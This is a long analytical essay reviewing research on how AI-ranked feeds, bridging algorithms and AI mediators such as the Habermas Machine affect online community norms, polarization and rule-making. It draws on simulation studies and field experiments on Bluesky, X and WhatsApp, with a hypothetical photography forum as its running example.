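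Comparing a simulation with an experiment on people is a better check. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, with 13,835 simulated users, also played by GPT-4o-mini, who read feeds of 40 real tweets. Adding two or four news posts to each feed made the simulated users engage more with news. An earlier experiment with people had found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. The match is encouraging but loose, because the human study measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

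Li and colleagues had no such human comparison for the largest effect in their simulation. When they moved the two added posts to the top of the feed, engagement with news rose from 0.23 to 1.62 actions per step, about seven times as much for the same posts. A language model may be more sensitive to the order of a list than a person scrolling on a phone. Li and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, and this result is a reason to test the effect of position. If position matters even half as much to people, ranking is more than a minor influence on what a community notices.

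### How feeds shape rules and networks

Critics of this view reply that AI recommendations partly shape a community's rules, members and networks. For example, ranking affects who turns up. In Matias's 2016 analysis of r/science, discussions that spent twice as long on the subreddit's top page had roughly 40% more newcomer comments, about the same as the average increase from posting the rules. Moderators were also more likely to remove newcomers' comments in those discussions. Matias did not assign time on the top page at random, so interesting topics may explain both the ranking and the extra newcomers, though moderators have to deal with the newcomers' comments in either case.

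Crowds of newcomers in turn lead to new rules. Kiene and colleagues describe a wiki about trends whose leaders banned pages on personal style after an influx of newcomers wrote about their own. If a recommender sends a forum thousands of people who are used to different norms, its moderators may write a rule they would not otherwise have needed. The rule would look like the community's own work, and it would be, but the recommender would have caused the problem it addressed.

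Feeds can also influence whose objections count. For *Affordances-in-Practice*, Van Raemdonck, Picone and Pierson (2025) interviewed 22 people who followed climate discussions on Twitter or Instagram, asking how users correct each other in public. On Instagram, norms depended heavily on content creators, while on Twitter they depended more on group loyalty. Van Raemdonck and colleagues point out that people can become leaders on norms through a large following or algorithmic amplification. Feeds can in turn affect who gains a following, since an experiment on X found lasting changes in whom users follow.

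Researchers would have to vary both ranking and rules to separate the two accounts. They could take 60 similar forums and switch a random half to chronological order. In half of the forums in each group, moderators would then post and enforce a rule that every criticism needs a reason. If rules matter more, forums with the rule should resemble each other under either ranking and differ from forums without it. If feeds change norms by changing who joins and who follows whom, forums with different rankings might look similar at first and differ more as their members and networks change. Researchers could also restore the original ranking, and if differences remained, something other than the current feed must be sustaining them.

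*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* already created six subreddits for this kind of work and randomly assigned participants to them, with two emphasizing civility. But six communities are too few to compare combinations of rules and rankings, and the discussions lasted only four weeks, about as long as the r/science experiment. Subreddits keep the same set of rules for about a year on average, so a test of whether feeds change the rules would have to run longer than that.

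## The view that AI can help divided groups agree

The moderators of the photography forum could post a rule that every criticism needs a reason, but the blunt camp might see the rule as a victory for the gentle camp and look for ways around it. Some researchers think AI could help the two camps agree on a rule. A ranking system could predict approval from both camps instead of clicks, and an assistant could look for wording that the other side would accept instead of only strengthening one member's argument.

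Agreement here can mean that the gap between the camps' approval of harsh replies shrinks, that both camps endorse the same written rule while still disagreeing about harshness, or just that they keep talking to each other. Researchers have tested all three, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others.

### Ranking posts by approval from both camps

Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, was an early use of bridging-based ranking to choose which user-written notes appear under misleading posts on X. *Birdwatch* (2022) reports that people with different politics found notes selected with bridging more helpful than notes selected without it.

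A simple bridging system first sorts people into camps, either by asking them or by finding people who vote alike. It then records or predicts what share of each camp approves of each post. It combines these shares into a score, for example by multiplying them, so that enthusiasm in one camp can't fully make up for dislike in the other. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose 100 members of each camp see three replies to a beginner's picture. The numbers are invented.

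| Reply | Upvotes from blunt camp | Upvotes from gentle camp | Total | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A witty insult | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.09 |
| A frank critique with reasons | 50 | 40 | 90 | 0.20 |
| "Nice" | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.0025 |

Adding up the votes puts the insult first, while multiplying the shares puts the critique first, because 0.50 × 0.40 is more than twice 0.90 × 0.10. But ranking only by how evenly the votes divide between the camps would put "Nice" first, although hardly anyone in either camp liked it. Two bridging-based systems can therefore show people very different posts.

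Bridging methods also depend on someone choosing the right groups to bridge. A feed that bridges blunt and gentle members could still favour posts that irritate film photographers. A feed that both groups like can also give a false picture of the forum's norms, as the simulated-feed experiments found.

### An experiment with five feeds

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) tested whether bridging brings opinions closer together. The researchers first asked about 500 Americans to upvote, downvote or pass on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, which it was.

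About 1,000 other people, half of them liberal, then rated their agreement with each claim from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and rated it again. Each person saw posts chosen in one of five ways, based on the earlier votes:

- **Random:** any three posts on the topic.
- **Engagement:** the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- **Personalized engagement:** the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
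- **Bridging:** the posts whose upvotes divided most evenly between liberals and conservatives.
- **Intelligence-based:** posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side tended to pass on. These should expose people to facts they might otherwise miss, and so make the group's average forecast more accurate.

Burton and colleagues measured consensus by drawing thousands of groups of 100 from the people who had seen each feed and calculating how much the variance of each group's opinions had changed. They measured accuracy in the same groups. The table shows how often a random group from the bridging or intelligence-based feed did better than a random group from another feed, averaged over three topics. A score of 50% means that neither feed did better overall.

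| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: accuracy of the group average | Intelligence-based: accuracy of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |

Bridging produced more consensus than the personalized feed, which most resembles what platforms use now, but less than every other feed, including the feed of random posts. Burton and colleagues call this partial support, but the criterion they set in advance was easy to meet, since bridging only had to score above 51% against any one of the other feeds. The 2026 version of their paper also reports partial support.

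Even the 65% could easily be luck. Each group of 100 contained about half of the people who had seen a feed, so results varied between groups about as much as they would if the researchers repeated the experiment with new people. By a rough calculation, bridging would score 65% or more about one time in five if the two feeds had the same effect. The scores against bridging are no more conclusive. Burton and colleagues used the rule that would put "Nice" at the top of the forum. A rule that requires substantial approval from both sides might do better.

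People who saw the personalized engagement feed rated its posts more insightful than people in any other condition rated theirs, by 0.30 to 0.71 standard deviations, and gave them more upvotes. Yet that feed did worst, on average, on consensus and on both kinds of accuracy. The ordinary engagement feed, whose posts people found the least civil and the most emotional, did better on accuracy than the intelligence-based feed. A platform that asked its users which feed taught them most could easily pick one that does worse on accuracy and consensus.

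The effects also varied widely between topics. Lorenz-Spreen adds in *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) that a better algorithm has little value "if users just leave the platform". The effects may be small on real platforms. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations in an experiment with 9,386 users.

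### Suggestions that take the other side into account

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts already written, an assistant can influence a message while its author is typing. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) studied whether such help changes whom people talk to. They recruited 711 Americans for 80 online sessions of 6 to 15 people. Each group discussed whichever of seven political topics divided its members most evenly.

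People talked in groups of three or four for four rounds of three minutes. After each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one, and about a third of them moved. In some sessions, the language model GPT-4o suggested a new message every time someone in the group posted. There were four conditions, with 20 sessions each:

- **No help.**
- **Individual help:** the model knew only the user's own opinion, and its instructions were to reinforce that opinion "even if it is divisive".
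- **Relational help:** the model also knew the opinions of the others in the group, and its instructions were to acknowledge their points and look for common ground.
- **Written advice:** people got no suggestions, but the screen constantly reminded them to do what the relational model did.

Huq and colleagues measured segregation with a correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. The correlation is 1 when people talk only to those who share their opinion and about 0 when they mix at random. With relational help, the correlation fell by 0.135 on average over the session, significantly more than without help. Individual help made no significant difference to the correlation, but the average opinions of different groups moved apart faster. Written advice made messages slightly more positive and had no detectable effect on segregation.

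Only 6.4% of people changed their opinion at any point. Those with help moved between groups as often as those without it, but ended up in more mixed groups. On the forum, this would be like blunt and gentle members continuing to comment on each other's pictures while disagreeing as much as before. This might still affect norms, because people who keep talking can correct false beliefs about each other.

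With relational help, the model wrote 37% of the messages, and people sent nearly all of these unedited, but a quarter of participants never used a suggestion. Those who relied on suggestions most also posted most, so the model's tone spread further than it would have if everyone had posted equally often. The messages people wrote themselves also became more positive. Without help, people's messages became less positive the more their opinions differed from the rest of their group's, and relational help largely removed this pattern.

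Huq and colleagues argue that this positive tone kept mixed groups together. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because they randomly assigned the kind of help, not the tone. The comparison with written advice is also weaker, because they ran those sessions in May 2026, at least nine months after the others, and so did not randomly assign people between the two. The assistant that gave individual help was unusually combative, which makes "no help" the fairer comparison for relational help. The participants were also anonymous strangers in a 12-minute discussion, unlike forum regulars, who remember old quarrels.

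### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used AI to write statements of common ground. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The system used Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated at the time.

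About five people each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements, and a second used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election, with a voting method that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to produce revised statements for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the participants never spoke to each other.

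Tessler and colleagues compared the system's first statements with those of human mediators in 75 groups. The mediators were ordinary participants who received some training and were promised a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words compared with 105), but group members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

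Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's percentage of a group from the majority's, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly as if one person in every five groups had switched to the majority. It did not change in 75 other groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. Showing the gentle camp's views to the blunt camp may therefore achieve little unless somebody works out what the two have in common.

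The mediator may not need to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged to a similar degree when the human mediator's statement won. The AI's main advantages were that it took seconds rather than minutes and could in principle read hundreds of opinions, but Tessler and colleagues tested it only on groups of up to five. In a later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking the endorsement of a much larger group might produce short, bland statements. For example, "Members should be considerate" would probably win votes from both camps on the forum without making clear whether a one-line put-down is acceptable.

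### Writing rules for WhatsApp groups

Moderators can already use AI to write rules, though usually only they give it input. Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Group Rules with AI*, watched 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India draft rules with Meta AI, the chatbot built into the app. The groups included families, university classes and a neighbourhood association. The administrators also commented on mock-ups of AI that would read a group's messages, report problems and warn offenders.

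Most administrators typed a short request and got 12 to 15 formal rules, with advice such as "Be respectful and inclusive" regardless of the group's purpose. They welcomed rules they had not thought of. The administrator of a support group for people with albinism, which affects vision, liked a suggestion to keep audio messages short and clear because members often used them. Someone else estimated that the chatbot had saved an hour or two of work.

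But the drafts often missed local norms. The administrator of a group for buying beauty products found no purchasing instructions in the draft, and a neighbourhood administrator had to change a ban on advertising so that residents could promote their own businesses. University administrators asked for stricter wording, while people who ran groups of friends wanted a friendlier tone and fewer rules. One administrator deleted a rule that family members should support each other "through thick and thin" because they already did. Another removed a rule about permanent bans and expected friends to mock him for posting any rules.

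Their fears were mostly about enforcement. They worried that an AI would mistake sarcasm or film references for abuse, especially in messages that mix languages. Nearly all opposed giving it sensitive messages, such as those about health or politics. Some thought a warning from an AI would offend a friend or sound too weak to a stranger. But a woman who ran a large group of mostly male computer science students wanted the AI to send warnings for her, because offenders might harass her if she sent them herself.

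These are reactions from 20 people to a drafting exercise and some mock-ups, so they can't show how members would respond to the rules. They do suggest that AI is most useful to large groups whose members barely know each other. In close groups, a written rule can seem like a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Whose agreement is it?

Sceptics suspect that AI-mediated agreement partly reflects the AI's wording. Participants who used the Habermas Machine said on two-thirds of occasions that the group statement expressed their current view better than their own paragraph did. When 200 people representative of the UK population used the system, opinions across groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Groups could reach the same conclusion because they reasoned well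 or because the mediator was biased, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found bias in the AI edits they measured.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved towards a position more often when the AI's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but their automatic measure of a text's position matched people's stated positions only moderately well (a correlation of 0.64), and it could not detect subtler influences, such as which reasons a statement mentioned first. A human mediator's choice of words can also influence a group, but a biased model could influence every forum that uses it.

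Another worry is that a search for common ground will play down minority views. In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave their views a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after people wrote criticisms. The chance to object seems to have protected minorities, so a system that drafts only one statement would be riskier. Although minority views ended up with more than their proportional weight, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in only 20% to 26%.

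Larger groups make this harder. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But a minority of 10%, spread evenly, would have only one member at each table, and if that person's point is left out at the first stage, it won't be considered at the second.

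Some critics reject consensus as a goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim for consensus. But according to the 2024 paper, a group statement can record a disagreement, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. For the forum, that might mean a rule creating separate threads for blunt and gentle criticism, which both camps could accept without changing their minds.

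The ritual view suggests a further objection, that members may not feel bound by a norm they did not negotiate. The Habermas Machine's participants wrote, criticized and voted alone, so they never saw an opponent concede a point. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that this leaves little room for trust and empathy to develop, and say nobody yet knows whether people need these to stick to an agreement. A post on Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

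However, members rarely negotiate their norms anyway. Many of the community leaders Kiene and colleagues interviewed had copied their rules from elsewhere, and newcomers accept rules that others wrote years ago. Spending 15 minutes writing and voting gives members more of a say than that. Several of the WhatsApp administrators felt they had no right to let an AI read the group's messages without members' consent, and one said she would seek consensus before adopting a rule it suggested. But another wanted a message without the chatbot's opening line that he could paste into the group, so his members would not have known there was a draft to discuss.

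Newer systems differ in how much of the deliberation they leave to people. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates it to AI representatives, because taking part directly means reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops. *Agora* (2026) uses AI characters to teach people how to find a consensus themselves. A forum could use Habermolt to settle a rule without most of its members joining the discussion, whereas with Agora the blunt and gentle camps would still have to argue with each other.

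## Do feeds change what seems normal, and what people do?

The blunt and gentle camps might agree on a rule with an assistant's help and then go back to a feed full of harsh replies. Whether the agreement would last depends on how feeds affect people outside the laboratory. A feed could change what members think is normal, their own attitudes, their dislike of the other camp or their behavior. According to the theory that engagement-ranked feeds divide communities, people see more hostility, conclude that it is normal and then produce more of it. Field experiments on real platforms have measured all four outcomes, and so far these effects look weaker than the theory requires. Most of the experiments are about American politics, so they apply to a photography forum only by analogy.

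### Perceived norms on Bluesky

Brady's Bluesky experiment tested the theory on people who already used the platform. The team recruited 2,000 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each of them to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the presidential election of November 2024:

- **Engagement-based:** posts that the participant was likely to react to came first.
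- **Chronological:** the newest posts came first.
- **Diversified extremity:** the ranking also used predicted engagement, but it pushed down toxic posts and accounts that post very often, and pushed up constructive posts.

Participants agreed to log in twice a day, post or react at least three times a week, and answer a weekly survey. Of these, 1,475 took part long enough to be counted. The team also collected about 20 million posts from across Bluesky to compare what participants believed with what people there wrote.

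The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Posts from accounts that participants did not follow were more often toxic. At the peak, 15.8% of these posts in their feeds were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from accounts they followed.

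If people judge what is normal by what they see, participants with the engagement-based feed should have thought such posts were more common and more acceptable. The table shows how their answers differed, on 100-point scales, from those of participants with the chronological feed. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Question | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
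| What share of Bluesky posts is political? | −3.2* | −1.0 |
| What share of Bluesky content is toxic and political? | −3.8* | −1.3 |
| What share of Bluesky posts is emotional? | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| How acceptable is it to post toxic political content? (two ratings) | −5.2* and −4.2* | −4.8* and −4.1* |

Every difference is in the opposite direction from the prediction. If anything, people who saw more political and toxic posts thought such posts were rarer.

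These lower guesses were also slightly closer to the truth. With the chronological feed, participants overestimated the shares of political and toxic posts by more than 30 points each, so a guess that was 3 or 4 points lower removed about a tenth of the error. The paper's supplement confusingly calls this a fall in accuracy. Its accuracy score is positive when people overestimate, so a lower score here means a smaller error. The size of the error also depends on what the team's classifiers counted as political or toxic, but those criteria were the same for all three feeds.

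With the engagement-based feed, participants erred in the opposite direction about approval, thinking others were a few points stricter than they really were. With the chronological feed, their beliefs about others were about right on average. The two ratings in the table's last row are how acceptable the participant thought other people would find it if the participant posted toxic political content, and how acceptable the participant found it when others did so. The supplement's tables show the reverse of what Brady says in Northwestern University's press release, which quotes him as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts".

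Participants' own tolerance fell as well. Seeing more toxic posts seems to have put people off them, and people who disapprove of something may assume that others do too. On the photography forum, the equivalent would be a feed full of insults making members more opposed to insults and more confident that the rest of the forum agreed. This is close to the opposite of pluralistic ignorance. This explanation doesn't account for why participants also thought political posts were rarer. Perhaps the engagement-based feed made Bluesky look like a place for art and books, even though classifiers found more politics in it. Its most common hashtags came from Bluesky's early communities of artists and readers, while the chronological feed had more partisan hashtags.

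The diversified feed did not correct participants' perceptions of how common such content was. Compared with the engagement-based feed, it made toxic political posts seem 3 to 4 points more acceptable, although one of the four comparisons behind that figure narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants whose feeds lost more of the contentious content did not judge norms more accurately. But the difference between a large and a small reduction was only about 2.5 percentage points of the feed, so a stronger change might still have an effect.

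These results are hard to reconcile with the simulated-feed studies, in which people who saw an engagement-ranked feed overestimated how normal contentious posts were. The difference may be due to what participants already knew. In a simulation, people can learn about the invented community only from the feed. Brady's participants already had Bluesky accounts, with posts and followers, so they could also draw on what they had learned before their eight weeks with a different feed. If this explanation is right, a distorted feed should mislead newcomers much more than regulars. To test this, a study should recruit people in their first week on a platform.

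People may also infer little about norms from the fact that a platform recommends something. Geber and Stahel found that labels such as "algorithmically recommended" did not change perceived norms. They also asked participants what they remembered about the label. Participants rated the statement that social contacts had recommended the post on a scale from 1 (do not agree at all) to 7. The average was only 3.0 among people who had seen "recommended by online friend", compared with 2.1 among people who had seen no label. The difference shows that some participants noticed the label, but many evidently did not take it in, so the experiment provides little evidence about recommendations that people do notice.

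### Attitudes on X

Brady's participants also gave their opinions on abortion, immigration, guns, the environment, taxes and health care. On a 100-point scale of extremity, opinions under the engagement-based and chronological feeds differed by less than half a point overall, and by at most slightly more than one point on any issue. None of these differences was statistically significant.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did find a change in attitudes. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at random within both groups, so they could measure the effect of starting to use the algorithm separately from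 the effect of stopping. The table gives both effects in standard deviations, again with asterisks for statistical significance.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18* | −0.01 |

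Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. For example, 25% of people who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. If turning the algorithm off fully reversed this shift, its overall effect on attitudes would be −0.12. The estimated effect was +0.02, with a roughly calculated 95% interval of about −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a full reversal.

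Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people followed. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. On X in 2023, posts by political activists were 27% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts by news outlets were 58% less likely. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear, compared with only 3% for liberal posts. Some people who started using the algorithm followed conservative activists they discovered there. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so these people would still have seen the activists' posts if they had switched back. When the researchers checked the chronological feeds of people who had spent the experiment on the algorithm, they found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

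Something similar could happen on the photography forum if members could follow each other. Suppose a ranked feed shows a gentle member posts by three witty, blunt critics, and she follows them. When the moderators later restore chronological order, she still sees the critics' posts. The change in her feed will look like a matter of taste because she chose to follow them, but she would not have found them without the ranking.

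Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were more open to persuasion, or reacted more strongly to a feed they had deliberately avoided. They were somewhat older, more educated and more interested in hard news than the others. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to make them alike on these traits, but reweighting can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. The data on feeds at the end of the experiment also come from only 599 people. A cleaner test would be to turn the algorithm on for a random group of newcomers, wait a few months, and then turn it off for a random half of them.

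The asymmetry changes how some older experiments can be interpreted. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Other experiments in the project, which removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources, also found no political effects. The chronological-feed experiment turned the algorithm off for people who were already using it, and doing that on X had no effect either. It can't show what the algorithm did when those users first encountered it, so it doesn't establish that feeds have little influence on politics, as many people concluded from the project's results. The platforms have also changed a good deal since 2020.

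None of these questions covered what conduct people approve of, and an opinion about Ukraine is not a norm. The experiment on X is relevant to norms mainly because people followed new accounts, which gave them new people to watch, and people learn what is normal by watching others. Gauthier and colleagues studied one platform under one owner, and the shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. The algorithm moved people in one direction, so the results are not evidence that feeds push two camps apart.

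### Dislike of opponents

Neither switch changed affective polarization on X, and the estimates are precise. Two other experiments changed it by targeting particular kinds of posts instead of replacing the whole feed.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model picked out political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants spent a week with nearly all of these posts pushed far down, while others spent a week with about eleven more of them a day, added at random positions. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those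 who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Participants also answered short questions inside the feed. Those shown fewer hostile posts felt less angry (by 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by 4 points), while those shown more felt angrier and sadder. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, these differences were no longer significant, but the change in feelings about the other party still was. This may help to reconcile the results from X with those of Milli and colleagues, who asked Twitter users how particular posts made them feel, since such reactions can be strong at the time but gone by the final survey.

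Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer experiment, the one with 9,386 users and a fall in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. Their extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, and they compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own:

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
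|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging without toxicity | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
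| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

All five estimates were in the same direction, and the differences between the rankings may be due to chance. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has widened every two and a half years in the United States. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. This was only one of ten outcomes the team had planned to test, but the result fits with what Piccardi and colleagues found. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the added news and the challenges to stereotypes.

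Another planned outcome, participants' estimates of how much support there was for partisan violence, was close to a perceived norm. The new rankings did not significantly change these estimates or participants' own support for partisan violence. So a feed can make people dislike their opponents a little less without changing what they think those opponents will tolerate.

In Brady's experiment, the engagement-based feed made people think that partisans disliked each other more than they appeared to in the chronological feed, especially after the election. One of the paper's referees also read the results as showing that the chronological feed reduced participants' own animosity. That finding deserves less weight because the team had made it an exploratory outcome, as the sample was too small to measure it reliably. Together with the answers about toxic posts, the results suggest that the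 engagement-based feed made people think the parties hated each other more while making open hostility seem less acceptable. A feed could do the same on the photography forum, where members might come to believe that the two camps hate each other but shouldn't express it openly.

### Conduct

Effects on what people do are the hardest to measure, because most people rarely post and even more rarely post anything hostile. Brady's team counted how often participants liked, shared, commented on or wrote each kind of contentious post, and concluded that the engagement-based feed had not increased this engagement. Some analyses in the supplement show small differences, but most are the opposite of what the theory predicts. Participants with the engagement-based feed engaged less with toxic posts (by 1.6 percentage points) and with negative ones (by 4.4 points), but slightly more with posts about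 political groups (by 0.5 points).

The team calculated that, for most kinds of content, these results could rule out decreases of about 50% to 70% and increases of about 100% to 175%. The engagement-based feed might therefore have raised people's engagement with some kinds of content by half without the experiment detecting it. For a platform with millions of users, that would be a large change. The study's rules may also have hidden some differences, because all participants had promised to log in twice a day and to do something on the platform three times a week.

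Piccardi and colleagues had a similar problem. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. People who saw fewer reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences in the number of new posts and replies. But the rates all moved in the direction the theory predicts, so these results should not count as evidence that conduct stayed the same. The researchers expect any effect to be small.

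Feeds change some simpler kinds of behavior, including whom people follow, as on X, and how long they stay. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings cut the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but raised it on X by 0.32. One of Brady's referees pointed out that Meta's chronological-feed experiment had also changed how people engaged with politics on the platforms, without changing their attitudes.

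*Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 235 million Bluesky posts to study whether people's writing changed after they started to engage with one of three feeds: News, Science or Blacksky, a feed run by and for Black users. It matched these people with others who had posted about as often, on similar subjects and in a similar style, but never engaged with that feed. For News, the study compared about 66,000 people with 75,000 others. After people first engaged with a feed, their writing became more formal and closer to the feed's in style and meaning, and it changed more in these ways than their matches' writing did. For News and Science, the change was mostly in subject and formality, while for Blacksky it extended to pronouns and to how people expressed emotions and reasoning. The writing of people who reposted from a feed moved towards the feed's most consistently.

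Members seem to be learning a community's descriptive norms, much as newcomers to a subreddit pick up its vocabulary. But nobody assigned the feeds at random, and the data show only when someone first reacted to a feed, not when they first saw it. A person who has just started a biology degree might both discover the Science feed and write more formally about biology. Matching people on their earlier writing can't rule this out if their interests were changing then. People also chose these feeds for a subject or a community, so the study is better evidence about the effects of joining a group than about the effects of engagement-based ranking.

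The contrast between the three feeds may still be informative, because the deepest changes were in the feed with the strongest group identity. Geber and Stahel found a related pattern in people's stated intentions. Participants who thought their own social circle discussed digital immortality, or approved of discussing it, were more likely to plan to discuss it themselves. Their plans had no clear association with what they thought social media users in general did, and a weaker association with what they thought those users approved of. These are correlations, and people may assume that their friends are like them. But if the pattern is causal, a feed of strangers arguing about politics should influence conduct less than a forum feed of regulars who know each other's names. The large field experiments have mostly tested feeds of strangers arguing about politics.

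### What happens when researchers randomize individuals

All the randomized field experiments above assigned feeds to individuals scattered across huge platforms. Bluesky had more than 5 million registered users in early 2024, so Brady's 1,475 participants were less than one in 3,000. Changing what so few people see hardly affects what everyone else does, so these experiments will not detect a norm shift that happens only when most of a community changes together.

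The copying model from earlier shows how large the difference can be. In that model, a feed that doubled the prominence of harsh replies turned the photography forum's blunt camp harsh within three rounds, whereas harshness almost disappeared without it. Suppose researchers test this feed by giving it to a random 1% of the camp. In the first round, harsh replies are about twice as common among these members as among everyone else. But both groups then read replies almost entirely from people without the feed, among whom harshness is dying out. Once hardly anyone writes harsh replies, even a feed that doubles their prominence can't show many of them.

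The table gives the results after three rounds, depending on who gets the amplified feed.

| Comparison | Harsh replies with the amplified feed | Harsh replies without it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of members against the rest | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| Half of the members against the other half | 57% | 31% | 25 points |
| A camp where everyone has it against a camp where nobody does | 90% | 4% | 86 points |

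With 1% of members treated, the experiment finds less than a tenth of the effect that the feed would have on a whole camp. With half of the members treated, the untreated half read the treated half's harsh replies, so their own share of harsh replies is 31% instead of 4%. This makes them a misleading control group, because they no longer show what the forum would be like without the amplified feed.

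Comparing individuals also misses anything that affects everyone at once. Between August and December 2024, from a month before Brady's experiment to a month after it, activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold, partly because people were leaving X. In a sample of 2,862 active accounts, those that had joined since September 2024 scored higher than older ones for moral outrage (0.27 compared with 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1), but not for toxicity. If the newcomers changed what was normal on Bluesky, they changed it for participants with all three feeds, so comparing the feeds would not reveal it. An experiment that gives a few thousand people a new feed could also miss changes in how journalists and politicians write. They write for a large audience and have no reason to change their style for so few readers, but they might if everyone had the new feed.

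Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate these wider effects, but they expect that changing a platform's ranking for everybody would reduce polarization by more than they found. That is plausible, but wider effects can also counteract a change. Moderators may not notice if ten members of a forum become harsher, but if a thousand do, they will probably write a rule and enforce it, so the final effect could be smaller than an experiment on individuals had suggested.

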